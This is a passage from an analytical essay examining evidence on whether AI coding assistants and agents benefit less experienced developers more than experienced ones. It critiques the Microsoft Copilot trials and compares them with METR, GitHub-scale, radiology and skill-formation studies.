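Researchers with Cui and colleagues' replication files could test whether new hires benefited more by giving each group its own weekly constants. If the large intention-to-treat gaps remained, the evidence for a greater benefit would be considerably stronger than in the weighted results. If the gaps shrank, much of the new hires' apparent advantage would be ordinary growth.

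### Other limits and the replies to them

Only the Microsoft trial has data on experience, so the other two trials cannot confirm these results. Because tenure is not total experience, a large gain among new hires could mean that Copilot helps weak programmers, or that it helps good programmers find their way around unfamiliar code.

The paper uses job levels recorded in March 2023, after the trial had begun, which may well bias the results against its finding. If the people promoted earlier in the trial were juniors who had been improving quickly, counting them as seniors would make juniors' gains look smaller.

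The treatment group's share of juniors was 6 percentage points higher than the control group's, which could inflate the overall effect. If juniors' output would have grown 20 points more than seniors' even without Copilot, the imbalance alone would add about 1.2 points to Microsoft's intention-to-treat estimate of 3.91%. Chance can easily produce an imbalance like this, but the constant for each developer does not correct for the difference in growth.

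Cui and colleagues also note that long-tenure developers were more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, so the estimate for that group may understate its effect on those who kept using it. They point out that junior and senior developers continued at similar rates, yet juniors still had larger estimated gains. That is a sensible reply, but it relies on a difference in gains that is not statistically significant.

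### How the claim changed between versions

The abstract of *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an early preview covering two companies, contained no claim about experience. By September 2024, a version covering 4,867 developers included one, and InfoQ reported that short-tenure and junior developers had gained the most.

The October 2024 slides for *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* give the strongest numbers, an increase of about 55% for "early-career developers" and no effect for late-career ones. These labels are misleading because the slides divide Microsoft's developers by time at the company, with a cutoff at about three years. The slides also use a different sample than the paper and give a higher estimate for Microsoft as a whole, 31.87%. The paper's figures for the two tenure groups are 39% and 13%, so the gap is about half as large.

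In the February 2025 introduction, Cui and colleagues wrote that Copilot "significantly raises" task completion only for newer and more junior developers, but in the results section they called the estimates noisy and "not statistically significant at conventional levels". Both statements could be true if the first refers to each group separately and the second to the difference between them. One group's gain can be statistically significant and the other's not, without good evidence that the two gains differ. The Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ made the easy mistake of treating the lack of a significant gain among longer-serving developers as the study's most interesting result.

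The June 2025 version kept only the February draft's more careful sentence about "suggestive evidence" that recent hires and junior developers drove the gains. It also added the intention-to-treat and quartile results. But its introduction still says that generative AI brings greater gains for "lower-ability workers", although nobody measured the developers' ability.

Public accounts were less cautious. Walsh reported gains of 27% to 39% for recent hires and more junior developers, and 8% to 13% for more senior ones. These figures are for tenure alone. Each range spans the estimates for three different outcomes and does not express statistical uncertainty. Demirer told Walsh that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect". The estimate for long-tenure developers' pull requests is 13%, with a standard error probably larger than the 12.88 for Microsoft as a whole,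 so the true effect could be zero or as large as the 39% estimated for new hires.

In the abstracts of both 2025 drafts and the published article, Cui and colleagues state without qualification that less experienced developers had "higher adoption rates and greater productivity gains".

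## Whether AI narrows skill differences: evidence from other studies

### What a narrower gap would require

Skill compression is a narrowing of the output gap between weaker and stronger workers. A larger percentage gain for less experienced developers does not guarantee it, because the result also depends on how much each group produced before. Suppose Copilot raises juniors' output by 40% and seniors' by 7%, as the Microsoft estimates suggest. If juniors start at 0.8 pull requests a week and seniors at 1.0, juniors rise to 1.12 and seniors to 1.07, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, with juniors slightly ahead. If the starting figures are reversed, juniors rise to 1.40 and seniors to 0.86, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.54. Seniors may well start lower in a company where they spend much of the week on design and review.

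Group averages can also hide what happens to the weakest workers. For example, two juniors might complete 0.4 and 1.2 pull requests a week without Copilot. If Copilot doesn't change the first junior's output but raises the second's to 1.84, their average rises by 40%, even though the weaker junior has fallen further behind the stronger one.

Splitting developers by their earlier output is therefore the most direct test in the Copilot experiments of whether AI narrows skill differences, and this split shows the weakest difference in pull request gains.

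Higher adoption among new hires could narrow a gap even if all users gained equally. A rough way to separate the effect of adoption from that of gains per user is to multiply each group's adoption rate by its estimated gain. For short-tenure developers, 0.816 × 39% gives an average rise of about 32%. For long-tenure developers, 0.721 × 13% gives about 9%. If users in both groups had gained 26%, the averages would have been about 21% and 19%. The well-established difference in adoption therefore explains little of the difference between the averages. Most of it comes from the estimated gains, which could differ by chance.

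### Writing, customer support and business advice

Most early experiments with generative AI found larger gains for weaker or newer workers. Shen and Tamkin (2026) review several of them in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Noy and Zhang found this pattern in a writing experiment, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found it in a call centre that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more customer issues on average, and the less experienced and less skilled gained most.

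Peng and colleagues also found that novices benefited more, in an experiment with Copilot itself. Freelance developers who had the tool wrote a simple web server about 56% faster than those who did not. But this is not fully independent support for the workplace trials, because Sida Peng and Mert Demirer worked on both. The task also suited the tool unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the developers could see the tests their code had to pass, and that similar programs were probably common in the AI's training data.

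*AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. The review counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it requires. More than 70% of the experiments reviewed used simple tasks. The review also warns that some novices' gains may come from handing in the AI's output unchanged. That would raise a weak worker's score to roughly the AI's level, while a strong worker already above that level would gain little.

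Otis and colleagues found that advice from GPT-4 widened performance differences among small-business owners in Kenya. It improved results for owners whose businesses were already doing well and worsened them for those who were struggling. Judgment may matter more in running a business than in drafting a letter, because an owner has to decide which advice to follow and then carry it out.

In their February 2025 draft, Cui and colleagues cited Aidan Toner-Rodgers's paper on materials scientists as another example of stronger workers gaining more. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, so the paper should not count as evidence here. The June draft of the Copilot study no longer cites it.

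### Experienced developers working on familiar code

Becker and colleagues ran their trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

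Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on this subject.

The trial had no inexperienced group, so it cannot show directly that novices gain more. But AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew better. This fits the tenure results at Microsoft, since a recent hire has more to gain from help with the code than someone who helped write it. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about such subgroups.

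The slowdown may not have lasted either. METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part.

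### AI-written code on GitHub

A much larger study gives the strongest evidence against the idea that AI narrows skill differences among programmers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits made by 160,097 developers between 2019 and 2024.

Daniotti and colleagues found that in the United States, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%. Newcomers' higher use matches the adoption results at Microsoft. But only experienced developers showed a productivity gain, with a move from no AI to 29% AI-written code associated with 6.2% more commits per quarter. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. The researchers suggest that experienced developers may be quicker to interpret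 AI-generated code and spot its mistakes.

The sample is large, but nobody randomized who used AI, so the results could partly reflect when people chose to start using it. For example, if newcomers tried AI and then lost interest in their hobby projects, that could hide a real benefit. The study also measures experience by years on GitHub, so a programmer with a long career in private code who joined the site in 2023 would count as a beginner.

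### Radiologists and a misleading link with skill

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring, Salz and colleagues found no link between radiologists' experience and how much they benefited from AI. They studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 conditions in chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The radiologists gave each condition a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far this was from a reference value. The effect of AI on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3.

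Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists improved. When the researchers used all three to predict each radiologist's benefit, the group with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and the group with the lower by 0.09. Both intervals extend about 0.3 points either side, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The AI's accuracy mattered more than the radiologists' background, because its wrong predictions made their judgments worse.

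Yu and colleagues also show how easily chance variation can create a false link between low skill and large gains. The same kind of variation could distort the Copilot study's split by earlier output. If researchers measure skill and improvement on the same X-rays, a radiologist who was merely unlucky without AI will seem both unskilled and helped by AI. When the team measured them this way, each extra point of unassisted error went with 0.31 points of apparent benefit, a highly significant result. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

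### Do coding agents change the pattern?

Copilot's autocompletion left most of the work to the developer, whereas coding agents write and edit whole sections of code. Agents could help beginners more than experts by doing the parts beginners cannot do, or they could help experts more because using an agent well requires giving it sensible tasks and noticing its mistakes.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compare these tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Demirer and Musolff also worked on the Copilot experiments. The researchers match each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compare how their commits changed. They distinguish agents that work alongside the developer in real time from autonomous agents that complete assigned tasks alone.

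The table divides developers into quarters by how many commits they made before adopting each tool. The gains are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, with average weekly commits before adoption in brackets. For autonomous agents, the gains count only the agent's commits, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Developers by earlier activity | Autocompletion | Real-time agents | Autonomous agents |
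|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 85% (0.9) | 217% (0.4) | 105% (0.3) |
| Second quarter | 26% (3.3) | 113% (1.5) | 35% (1.4) |
| Third quarter | 21% (7.8) | 79% (4.2) | 17% (4.0) |
| Most active quarter | 21% (24.4) | 62% (20.7) | 7% (20.2) |

With autocompletion, almost all of the difference in gains comes from the quarter of people who had been making less than one commit a week. Gains among the other three quarters are nearly equal. The Microsoft experiment does not show the same large gain among the quarter of developers with the lowest earlier output. Its estimate for their commits is a 21% effect, but that estimate is imprecise. The lowest quarters in the two studies may contain different kinds of people, such as occasional open-source contributors on GitHub and managers at Microsoft.

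With real-time agents, the gain shrinks at each step from the least active quarter of developers to the most active. These agents nearly double the least active quarter's output relative to the most active quarter's (3.17 ÷ 1.62), while autocompletion raises it by about 53% (1.85 ÷ 1.21). But the gap in the number of commits still grows, since multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.9 extra commits a week for the least active quarter and 13 for the most active.

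These results are better evidence of differences by activity than by skill. An expert who works mainly in private repositories, whose code the public cannot see, could fall into the least active quarter. Different people also adopted different tools, and some may have adopted them just as they became busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a tool for packaging software that does not use AI, and found that its adopters' commits rose by 23%. They treat this as an upper limit on the bias, since Docker may itself make developers more productive. The gains from real-time agents are far above that limit, but the 21% gain from autocompletion is below it.

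A narrower gap in commits may also make little difference to finished software. Real-time agents raised commits by 109% but new software releases by only 20%, because people still had to review and combine the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision, and completed work did not increase significantly. If senior developers do most of the reviewing, agents could raise juniors' pull requests partly by taking up seniors' time. Counts of pull requests would then show a narrowing gap but leave out the seniors' extra reviewing.

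### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies measure experience differently. The Microsoft experiment uses time at the company, Daniotti and colleagues use years on GitHub, and Demirer and colleagues use earlier commits. The same developer could therefore count as experienced under one measure but not another.

Whether AI narrows skill differences also depends on the task. AI can raise a beginner's performance on a short, self-contained exercise because a usable answer needs little checking. In a large codebase, its suggestions may conflict with unwritten rules, and an experienced developer is more likely to notice. But that developer may also have written the code faster without AI. Experience can therefore make AI output more useful but less necessary, and which effect is larger may vary with the tool and the project.

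The choice of outcome can also bias the comparison between junior and senior developers. METR timed tasks that developers had defined in advance, while the GitHub studies and the Copilot experiments counted commits or pull requests. Those counts miss much of what senior staff contribute.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants, 27 of them explicitly about productivity. Only six discussed developer experience as an influence on the results. Juniors tended to benefit more, while the findings for seniors ranged from gains that juniors did not share to a fall in productivity. Wittig and colleagues describe this as "a trend but no clear consensus".

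The trend is a little weaker than it looks, because the five papers the review cites for larger gains among juniors include METR's trial, which had no junior developers. The review includes the Copilot experiments but does not cite them on this point. It also finds that 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

### Output, skill and jobs

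Juniors' skills may not catch up even if their output does. In a study at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who had never used the Python library Trio. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, perhaps because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of coding experience, though only four participants had less than four years. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior.

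Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who delegated all the coding finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups had only four and seven members, respectively, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect the people in each group rather than how they used the assistant. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it did not measure effects over months of work.

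Other experiments have found mixed effects on how well people later perform without AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had studied with AI did better on a later test without it. The benefit was about a quarter of what students without AI learned in the same session, and a smaller gain remained a week later. But students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later work without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

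In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this difference alone does not show that AI harmed their learning, though it does show that people's results with AI can be a poor guide to their ability without it.

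The number of pull requests juniors completed at Microsoft doesn't measure how much they learned. A new hire could complete more with Copilot while learning the codebase more slowly, or could learn faster by reading good suggestions. The Copilot experiments did not test what developers could do after losing access.

Larger gains for juniors do not mean that employers will want more of them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, although the economic effects in Denmark were negligible.
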